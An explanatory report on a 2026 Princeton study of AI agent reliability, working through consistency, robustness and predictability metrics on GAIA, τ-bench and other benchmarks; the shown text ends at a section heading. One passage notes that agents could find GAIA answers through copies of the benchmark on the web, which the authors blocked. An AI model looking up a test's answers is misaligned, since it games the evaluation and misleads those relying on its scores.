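# Trends in AI accuracy and reliability: how fast each improves and how certain the comparison is

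## What accuracy and reliability mean, and why their rates are compared

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a database. Developers mostly judge agents by their accuracy, which is the average share of attempts that succeed on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way). Reliability describes the pattern of an agent's successes and failures, starting with whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Accuracy has risen quickly from one generation of models to the next. In 2026 a group at Princeton University reported that reliability has risen much more slowly. If that is right, it affects how soon agents can work without supervision.

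Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time and fails the same 40, while Agent B has a 60% chance on every task. A single run of the benchmark will hardly distinguish them, since A scores exactly 60 and B usually scores between 55 and 65. Running every task five times makes the difference clear. A succeeds all five times on 60 tasks and never on the other 40. B, if its attempts are independent, succeeds all five times on about eight tasks, never on about one, and some of the time on about 91.

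A user would treat the two very differently. In the Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed set of failures lets an organisation divide the work between people and the agent, and lets developers work on the cause of each failure. B allows neither. Their example is an airline's customer-service agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. Some customers are then refused money that others in identical circumstances received, which angers them and may also create a legal problem for the airline.

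A's advantage depends on the user being able to recognise the 40 bad tasks. The user has the same 60% chance of success with A as with B on a new task unlike anything A has tried before. B can be the better choice when a success is easy to verify, as with code that can be tested, because the user can let B try again. After five tries at each task, B will have solved about 99 of the 100 at least once, while A will still have solved 60.

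A and B differ in repeated-run reliability, which is how consistently an agent gets the same outcome when it runs the same task several times under the same conditions. "Outcome" here means success or failure, so two different wrong answers count as the same outcome.

### The two benchmarks

The Princeton group ran its agents on two benchmarks, GAIA (General AI Assistants) and τ-bench. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that people find tedious but not conceptually hard. One asks for the enrolment figure of a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Another comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. Every question has one short correct answer, and a program compares the agent's answer with it, allowing only small differences in format.

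The questions have three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and tools human annotators needed. The first level covers up to five steps and one tool, the second covers five to ten steps and several tools, and the third has no limit. Mialon and colleagues held back the answers to 300 questions for a public leaderboard. The Princeton runs use 165 questions whose answers are public.

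In 2023, human respondents scored 92% on GAIA and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The best agents have since narrowed that gap. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists 15 agents from the 2026 runs, with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%.

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, imitates customer service. As Rabanser and colleagues describe it, each task has a simulated customer with a history, preferences and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks with this customer over many turns. It can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow the company's rules on matters like refunds and change fees. At the end a program compares the database with the state it ought to be in, and the attempt succeeds only if the two match.

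τ-bench has a retail half and an airline half, and the study uses the airline half. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, among them wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton group kept the other 26. That is a small number. In a single run, one task more or less moves accuracy by almost four percentage points on τ-bench, against 0.6 on GAIA.

On both benchmarks, the model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. On GAIA, the Princeton scaffold has the model reason about the task, choose an action such as a web search, read the result and repeat these steps until it produces an answer. On τ-bench, the scaffold presents the available tools and turns the model's structured requests into database operations.

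The choice of scaffold may matter as much as a model's settings. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on GAIA at a low reasoning setting in one scaffold and 55.8% at a high setting in another, where the run cost two and a half times as much. The gap is only four questions out of 165, too few to show which combination is better, but the run with more reasoning showed no visible gain in accuracy. Strictly, an accuracy figure therefore describes a model and scaffold together. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that others could produce qualitatively different reliability profiles.

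### Why the same task can end differently

A language model can return different outputs for the same input, although most people expect software to return the same one. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate at each step. The software around it then usually picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely candidates. At zero, the software always picks the top one, which removes this source of variation.

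Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and ran each task five times. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so the group ran those models at the providers' default settings. Those runs may therefore still involve some sampling.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can differ between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the standard double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order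 of addition, and so can the way the chip schedules its work. The discrepancy is nearly always harmless, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

For a chatbot this might mean a different adjective, but for an agent it might mean a different search query, which brings up different pages and leads to a different next step. GAIA results also vary because the agents work on the live web, where pages and search results change. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), live retrieval and long chains of steps together make correctness on a GAIA question inherently random from run to run. τ-bench doesn't use the live web, but a prompted language model plays the customer, and its messages can vary too.

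A GAIA agent that answers correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday has not necessarily changed its behaviour, because the web may have changed instead. The distinction hardly matters to a user, but it matters to somebody comparing the reliability of newer and older models, and a repeated-run score does not separate the two causes. Changes to the web can make an agent look less reliable than it is, while the temperature setting may make it look more reliable. Many applications need some randomness to reach their best accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may overstate the reliability achievable in those applications.

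### Two meanings of "reliability"

Agents A and B differ in only one respect, but the Princeton group uses "reliability" to cover more than that. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the study, starts from what people expect of a reliable coworker. Such a person does not get something right today and wrong tomorrow (consistency), copes when conditions are imperfect (robustness), admits to being unsure (predictability) and makes mistakes that others can fix (safety).

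Each of these has a counterpart in agents. Consistency is whether an agent reaches the same outcome on repeated runs, takes similar steps and spends similar amounts of money and time. Robustness is how well it performs when a tool fails, a database field changes its name or a customer words a request differently. Predictability is whether users can tell from the agent's stated confidence when to trust it. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to verify a caller's identity, and how much harm follows. The study's overall reliability score averages the first three and leaves safety out. The three authors distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of those failures.

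Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failing for a set length of time under set conditions. Computing it requires an agreed definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system, and limits on the conditions in which the figure holds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the three exists yet for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and people may disagree over whether it failed. Nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions it will encounter. The conditions also change as the surrounding software, data and users change. The group therefore offers its metrics as a working measure while the field develops a formal theory, and notes that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, well before its theory matured.

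That defence seems fair, but it could mislead readers who know the older meaning of reliability. A benchmark supplies all three missing pieces: the grader defines failure, the task list defines the demands, and the test set-up fixes the conditions. An engineer who wanted the chance of completing one randomly drawn benchmark task without failure would compute accuracy. By that measure, A and B are equally reliable, and every gain in accuracy is a gain in reliability.

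Over a longer stretch of work, how the two agents compare depends on whether the tasks vary. If ten different tasks are drawn at random, each agent has less than a 1% chance of completing all of them. If the same task is repeated ten times, A has a 60% chance of succeeding every time, while B's chance is still below 1%. The Princeton metrics are meant to measure properties like this one, which an average success rate does not reveal. They can rise slowly even if agents fail much less often than they used to.

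### The claim and its history

This report examines the claim in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that, over two years, successive models have become much more accurate on agent benchmarks but only slightly more reliable, so the gap between the two is widening. The authors infer that reliability may need work of its own and will not improve as a by-product of capability.

The claim compares rates of improvement because comparing levels would mean little. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives all 15 agents a higher score for overall reliability than for accuracy, but this doesn't show that agents are more reliable than they are accurate, because the two scores measure different things on different scales. Comparing changes over time can at least show whether reliability also improves as models get better at the tasks. If it did, a company or a forecaster could learn most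 of what they need from accuracy alone.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two equally accurate agents can differ as much as A and B do if their accuracy is below 100%. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that limit.

The claim has gone through two versions. The preprint, dated 24 February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 24 March, Kahn (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* that reliability had improved at half the rate of accuracy on the general benchmark (GAIA) and one-seventh the rate on the customer service benchmark (τ-bench). Those ratios are hard to reconcile with the preprint, where reliability makes moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other,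 because a ratio also depends on how fast accuracy rose. But Kahn also counts 14 metrics where the study has twelve, and his figures need some caution.

The final version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), came out in June. It covers a revised set of 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the authors maintain that the general trend holds. They also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers during a test, including through copies of the benchmark on the open web. They corrected the formula for outcome consistency, their score for repeated-run reliability, after four readers independently told them that the preprint's version mistakenly gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all have the same outcome.

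## How agreement across repeated runs is scored

Outcome consistency is the Princeton study's score for repeated-run reliability. To compute it, an experimenter has the agent attempt every task K times (five in that study), and a grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The share of successes on one task is p̂ ("p-hat"). The hat distinguishes this observed share from p, the agent's underlying chance of success on the task, which nobody can observe directly.

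### From five runs to a score

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a task's results is p̂(1 − p̂). This is 0 when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when half of them succeed. Dividing the variance by 1/4 gives a measure of disagreement between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a measure of agreement:

1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

A benchmark's outcome consistency is the average of this score over all its tasks. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. It cannot score 0 because five runs cannot split evenly. The table also gives the scores under the preprint's faulty formula.

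| Successes in five runs | p̂ | Corrected score | Preprint's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The score is closely related to the chance that two runs of a task agree, which is p² + (1 − p)². Doubling that chance and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². A score of 0.36 therefore corresponds to a 68% chance of agreement, and a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, the same as for two coin flips. The previous section's imaginary Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time, so it scores 1. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its underlying score is 0.04.

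The score is U-shaped when plotted against the success rate. One success in five gives the same score as four in five, and an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's tracker, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Given the lowest-ranked agent's accuracy, consistent successes can account for at most 0.17 of its 0.80. The rest comes from tasks it mostly or always fails.

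This shape complicates any comparison over time. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, and that chance rose from 10% to 90% over several generations, its outcome consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0 when the chance reached 50%, then climb back to 0.64. Real agents find some tasks much easier than others, which keeps their scores higher, but an agent with average accuracy a still cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.44 for an accuracy of 16.7%, 0 for 50% and 0.36 for 80%.

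The U-shape helps explain two of the Princeton results. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency on GAIA usually rises or falls steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, although they note that one might expect the medium tasks to be the most variable. An agent whose success rates stay on one side of 50% would produce that pattern. They also compared the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 that have no known errors. Accuracy was much higher on those 26, but consistency did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent fails a task every time if the answer key is wrong, which counts as perfect agreement.

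### What five runs do to the score

Using only five runs biases the score upwards. The derivation below is this report's, not Princeton's. It assumes that runs are independent and that the agent's chance of success on a task is p in every run.

Under those assumptions, p̂ has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The average of p̂² is its variance plus the square of its average, or p(1 − p)/K + p². Subtracting this from p gives the average of p̂(1 − p̂), which is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/K). The expected score is therefore:

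1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − 1/K)

With unlimited runs, the last factor becomes 1 and the score equals its true value, (2p − 1)². With five runs, the factor is 0.8. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and one time in sixteen they all have the same result. Agent B's expected score is 0.23 instead of 0.04.

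The expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score, so differences between agents appear a fifth smaller than they are. Two agents with true scores of 0.40 and 0.80 would get 0.52 and 0.84. Correcting for this would widen the tracker's range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84.

The bias should not change the order of the agents, because all of them had five runs. It would make a trend line fitted to outcome consistency a fifth too shallow, but would not affect a line fitted to accuracy. That difference is too small to explain a severalfold gap between the two rates.

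### The error in the preprint

The preprint used the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of the number of runs, K. Statisticians do this to estimate the spread of a large population from a small sample. It makes the result K/(K − 1) times as large, or 1.25 times for five runs. The preprint then divided this variance by p̂(1 − p̂), the variance implied by the task's success rate.

For every task with mixed results, that ratio is 1.25. One minus 1.25 is −0.25, which the calculation clipped to 0, so these tasks scored 0. Tasks whose runs all agreed have no variance and scored 1. The preprint's outcome consistency was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

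Princeton's own explanation is that the K/(K − 1) factor caused the problem. But removing that factor alone would not have fixed the formula, because the ratio would have been exactly 1 for every mixed task, and the score exactly 0. The corrected formula has a smooth scale because it divides by a fixed 1/4.

With that fixed denominator, the K/(K − 1) factor would be useful because it exactly removes the bias derived above. However, a task with a three-to-two split would then score −0.2, which is awkward to report. The Princeton group left the factor out on purpose because it wanted to describe the runs it had observed, not estimate a hypothetical population. That is a fair choice for a leaderboard, but it is less suitable for comparing generations of models, where the aim is to learn how the agents behave in general.

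The June 2026 correction gives mixed results some credit, so it can only raise the average for a given set of runs. It also makes the score less dependent on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets the same outcome in all five runs on 59% of tasks, but in all ten runs on only 35%. The preprint's score for this agent would therefore have kept falling as the group added runs, while the corrected score settles at 0.64.

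The formula's effect on the published scores is harder to isolate, because the same revision added new models and repaired the GAIA scaffold. Before the repair, a missing software component made the agent fail every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent.

### Any attempt or every attempt

Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, summarise repeated runs and give no credit for consistent failure. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Rabanser and colleagues describe pass@k as a measure of best-case capability and pass^k as a measure of strict consistency. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

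Experimenters do not know p, so they estimate both measures from the runs they have. Suppose a task has n runs, of which c succeed, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The usual estimators are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass@k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. For example, five runs can be paired in ten ways. If three of the runs succeed, three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, which is too high on average, for the same reason that outcome consistency is. Counting groups avoids this bias. A benchmark's figure is again the average over its tasks.

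An agent that always fails scores 0 on both measures, as most users would want. The drawback of pass^k is that it combines accuracy with consistency, so a higher score may mean that an agent repeats its successes more dependably or just that it has more successes to repeat. The score also falls as k grows, so it means little unless k is stated.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that some of the k attempts succeed and others fail. For two attempts, the gap is 2p(1 − p), half the amount subtracted from 1 in outcome consistency. For three attempts, it is 3p(1 − p).

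### What three attempts reveal about GPT-6 Astra

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these figures for a recent model. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group of friends from a folder of emails, saved web pages and chat messages. Koc, Washikar and colleagues tested twelve models in five scaffolds, which they call harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, except that one model was missing from one scaffold. Each combination attempted every task three times, for a total of 53,100 runs.

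OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. At least one of three attempts passed in 75.1% of cases, and all three passed in 48.8%. Each case is three attempts at one task in one scaffold at one effort level, and Astra's figures cover 1,500 cases.

If every task were equally hard for Astra, each attempt would have a 62.5% chance of success. At least one of three attempts would then succeed about 95% of the time, and all three about 24% of the time. Both reported figures are far from this. The three pass rates are enough to work out how often Astra succeeded zero, one, two or three times:

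| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra succeeds every time on about half of the tasks, fails every time on about a quarter, and has mixed results on the remaining 26%. That puts it closer to Agent A from the previous section than to Agent B. An agent exactly like A would have no mixed results, and an agent exactly like B would have them on 70% of tasks.

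Cubing Astra's 62.5% accuracy would understate its chance of three successes in a row by half. Relying on accuracy alone would also greatly overstate the value of trying again. If all tasks were equally hard, two more attempts after a failure would produce at least one success 86% of the time. Astra's figures imply only about 34%, because most of its failures are on tasks that it fails every time.

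The same figures give Astra an outcome consistency of about 0.65 after correction for the bias caused by having few runs. The Princeton formula would have given 0.77 on average with three runs and 0.72 with five. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable, even if the studies use the same formula.

Models with almost the same accuracy can differ in how often they repeat a success. Koc and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0% of single attempts and passed all three in 29.4% of cases. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was slightly more accurate, at 47.4%, but passed all three in only 26.0%. The difference is larger between Astra and GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model with 18.8% accuracy. When one attempt succeeded, the other two also succeeded 78% of the time for Astra and 45% for Luna. Luna's outcome consistency could still be higher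 than Astra's, because Luna fails so many tasks on every attempt. Its published figures are compatible with any value between 0.59 and 0.79.

Average scores show almost none of this variation. For a given model and scaffold, the pass rate typically varied by only two percentage points between the three attempts, because about as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure.

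Some of Astra's mixed results may come from inconsistent grading. On 90 of the 100 tasks, a language model judges the agent's work against a list of criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets every one. When the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both passes and fails. GAIA and τ-bench avoid this problem because ordinary programs do the grading.

Strict criteria can also make agents look inconsistent over details that some users would consider minor. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts across all models chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision, which the user had asked for. An agent could recommend the right restaurant three times and pass on only some of those attempts.

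### Consistency of steps and costs

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes two identical orders, once charging the customer's card before it checks the stock and once after. Both orders go through, but if something interrupts the agent halfway, one customer may have paid for an item that is not available. Varying routes also make it harder for an auditor to check what the agent did.

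The group measures this with two scores for trajectory consistency, where a trajectory is the sequence of actions in a run. The first score compares the mix of actions. The group calculates what share of each run's actions were searches, file reads and so on, and compares these shares between every pair of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second score compares the order of actions using the Levenshtein distance, divided by the length of the longer sequence. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. For both scores, the group averages over all pairs of runs and all tasks and subtracts the result from 1.

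Suppose that in one run the agent searches, opens a page, searches again and answers, while in another it searches twice, opens a page and answers. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so the score for order is 0.5.

The formulas guarantee that an agent never scores lower on mix than on order, because any actions that two runs share in the same order also count towards a shared mix. Rabanser and colleagues report that agents score much higher on mix, and they call this a "what but not when" pattern. On Princeton's tracker, every agent scores higher on mix, with scores from 0.77 to 0.90 for mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Only the size of the gap, between 0.09 and 0.19, is informative about the agents, and it is difficult to say what size would be large.

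Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls to outside services vary between runs of the same task. For each resource, the group divides the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation. The score is e raised to the power of minus the average of these coefficients. If no resource varies, the score is 1. If the standard deviation of each resource is half its mean, the score is 0.61. The tracker's scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to a typical variation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean, enough to complicate budgeting. For most models, resource use on GAIA becomes less predictable as tasks get harder. The effect is strongest for Gemini and many Claude models, which take more actions on hard tasks.

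These scores can differ from outcome consistency. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15 agents but the lowest scores for both mix and order of actions, so it mostly fails, but through a different sequence of actions each time. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency has above-average scores for both mix and order.

### Consistent and wrong

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for the same kind of disagreement in coding agents. Mehta gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, and ran each task five times. The agent submits a code patch, and the project's own tests check whether it fixes the bug. Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied between runs and how similar the commands and patches were.

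| Model | Bugs fixed, share of runs | Variation in steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches | Tasks with five patches, none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 33 |

Across the 200 combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps correlated only weakly with differences in the commands (0.14) and slightly negatively with differences in the patches. A team that monitored only the length of its agents' runs would therefore learn very little about whether the agents were doing the same work each time. Claude's number of steps varied the least, but its patches were the least similar. Mehta describes Claude's patches as the most consistent, but the figures show the opposite.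 Gemini had the most similar commands and patches, partly because it got stuck repeating the same commands.

The last column matters most for outcome consistency. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, and none of the patches passed the tests. Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure, because the run finishes normally and nothing alerts the user. Under the Princeton formula, each of these tasks scores a perfect 1. Llama 4's 33 silent failures alone would give it an outcome consistency of at least 0.66, although it fixed the bug in only 18% of its runs.

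Mehta concludes that the agents misread a bug report in the same way each time. The five failed patches for a task were far more alike than patches for different tasks, but this is weak evidence because any five attempts at the same bug will involve much of the same code. A faulty test that rejects correct patches would also make all five submissions fail, and might explain some of the eight tasks that no model solved in any run.

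Consistent failures like Agent A's are an advantage only if developers can correct them or users can recognise them, and Mehta's results suggest that neither is easy. Asking GPT-5 to explain its understanding of the bug before editing any code raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking it to write a failing test first reduced its silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, but its success rate was 44.0%. Silent failures tended to come from shorter runs, but the correlation (−0.26) was too weak for users to rely on run length to recognise them.

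## How the overall reliability score is built, and how much of it is accuracy

Consistency of outcomes makes up only one ninth of the Princeton study's overall reliability score, and consistency of steps and costs makes up two ninths. Robustness and predictability make up a third each, and they largely determine how fast the overall score rises as agents become more accurate.

### Robustness

A robustness score compares an agent's accuracy under some disturbance with its normal accuracy:

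robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under a disturbance by its normal success rate, so an agent that normally solves 60% of tasks and solves 54% under the disturbance scores 0.9. They compute this ratio for three kinds of disturbance. They test fault robustness by making calls to tools and outside services fail at random, with time-outs, server errors or garbled replies. They test environment robustness by changing the format of the data but not its meaning, so that "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. They test prompt robustness by having GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but all the original information.

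The fault test seems milder than it sounds. The software simulates a failure in 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retries up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 10.5% of simulated failures, or about 2% of all calls. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, an agent that made ten calls would receive an error in about one run in five. Eight of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker have a fault robustness of 1.00.

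Most agents have little room to improve on robustness as a whole. Twelve of the 15 score between 0.92 and 0.99, and the average is 0.93. If every agent reached 1, the average overall reliability score would rise by only 0.025. Prompt robustness varies most, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that fault and environment robustness scores are largely near the maximum, and that their tests cover only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

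The cap at 1 also biases scores slightly downward. An agent unaffected by a disturbance will still do slightly better or worse in the second test by chance. The cap removes the chance gains but not the losses, so such an agent scores below 1 on average.

Dividing by normal accuracy is meant to separate robustness from capability, but it penalizes weak agents more for the same absolute loss. A drop of ten percentage points halves the score of an agent with 20% accuracy but lowers the score of an agent with 80% accuracy by only an eighth. The weakest agents have still scored well on robustness. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists the model's robustness as 0.98 on τ-bench, where its accuracy is 20.5%.

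### Predictability

After each task, the group asks the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that its answer or solution is correct. The agent can see the full record of its work when it gives this rating. Three metrics compare the ratings with the results.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The group sorts tasks into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. If an agent states 90% confidence on a set of tasks and solves 55% of them, the gap for that bin is 0.35. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin.

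Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores about 0.5. The published formula gives no credit for ties, whereas the standard calculation counts each tie as half. Ties are likely when an agent often reports the same round numbers.

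The Brier score combines the two. For each task, the group takes the stated confidence c as a number between 0 and 1 and the outcome y as 1 or 0, and squares the difference:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that states 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. At 50% confidence, the penalty is 0.25 either way. An agent gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of success, which is why statisticians call this a proper scoring rule.

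The three metrics can give different scores for the same agent. Agent A from the first section always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks. Suppose it states 100% confidence on those and 0% on the rest. It then scores 1 on all three metrics. If it instead states 60% on every task, its calibration is still perfect, but the user can no longer use its confidence to decide which answers to check, and its Brier-based score falls to 0.76.

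An outside reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a public review site, objects that self-reported confidence is often poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the question, and would prefer a more direct measure of the model's uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the final paper that ordinary users of commercial models cannot see a model's internal probabilities, and that the alternatives require extra models or labelled data. That is a good reason to measure what users can get, but it also means the reliability score can change when models report their confidence differently, even if they do their tasks exactly as before.

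### How confidence ties predictability to accuracy

An agent that always states 100% confidence loses nothing when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Its calibration does too. More generally, if an agent has accuracy a and states the same confidence c on every task, its predictability is:

1 − a + 2ac − c²

If an agent always states the same confidence c, each extra point of accuracy adds 2c − 1 points of predictability. The gain is 0.8 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 80%, even though the agent is no better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong.

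The tracker's 15 agents come close to this pattern. Their predictability rises by 0.59 points for each point of accuracy. (This report made this and the section's other tracker calculations from Princeton's rounded figures.) If all 15 had stated 80% confidence on every task, the formula would give scores that differ from the real ones by only 0.04 on average. The agents do vary their confidence, but their accuracy alone would produce most of the differences in their predictability scores.

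However, a weak agent can be as predictable as a strong one if its stated confidence is as low as its accuracy. An agent that always states its true average accuracy, a, has a predictability score of 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 at 80% accuracy, 0.75 at 50% and 0.84 again at 20%. Some weak agents do show this pattern on GAIA. In Princeton's GAIA table, an agent with 33.2% accuracy has a calibration score of 0.81, so its average stated confidence cannot have been above about 52%. Its predictability is 0.78, the same as that of an agent with 76.2% accuracy. On GAIA alone, predictability rises by only 0.35 points per point of accuracy.

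Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has clearly improved in newer models and suggest that training has reduced overconfidence. Calibration would also improve if models stayed equally confident while their accuracy rose to match. Training probably explains part of the change, since Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident on GAIA, but the calibration score alone cannot separate the two explanations.

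### The aggregation formula

The group combines the scores as follows, where trajectory consistency is the average of the scores for the mix and the order of actions:

consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource) / 3

robustness = (fault + environment + prompt) / 3

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The predictability score uses only the Brier-based metric. Calibration and discrimination, which that metric already reflects, are not counted separately. Safety is also left out, so only eight of the study's twelve metrics enter the overall score.

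Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists the model's τ-bench scores as 0.804 for consistency, 0.695 for predictability and 0.922 for robustness. The formula averages the three to give 0.81.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% should not get a high score just because catastrophes are rare. They report a separate safety score, calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracting the result from 1. But this score is also an average, and the agent in their example would get 0.99, so readers have to look at severity separately to see the danger.

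Leaving safety out of the overall score hardly affects the comparison with accuracy. If safety counted as a fourth equal part, the overall score would rise by 0.25 points per point of accuracy across the 15 agents, instead of 0.26.

### The highest- and lowest-ranked agents

The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Comparing it with the highest-ranked agent shows where the difference in overall reliability comes from.

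| | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 77% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 | |
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 57.9 points | |

About three quarters of the gap comes from predictability, and Claude 3 Haiku's low score there is mostly due to overconfidence. On τ-bench, its accuracy is 20.5% and its calibration score is 0.33. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 88%. An agent with the same accuracy that stated 88% confidence on every task would have a predictability score of 0.38, the same score Princeton reports for Claude 3 Haiku.

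If the model had always stated its true average accuracy on each benchmark, its predictability would have been 0.86 and its overall reliability 0.83. It would then have ranked seventh instead of last, while still failing five tasks out of six. The overall score therefore reflects more than accuracy, but a buyer cannot judge from it whether an agent is useful.

### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

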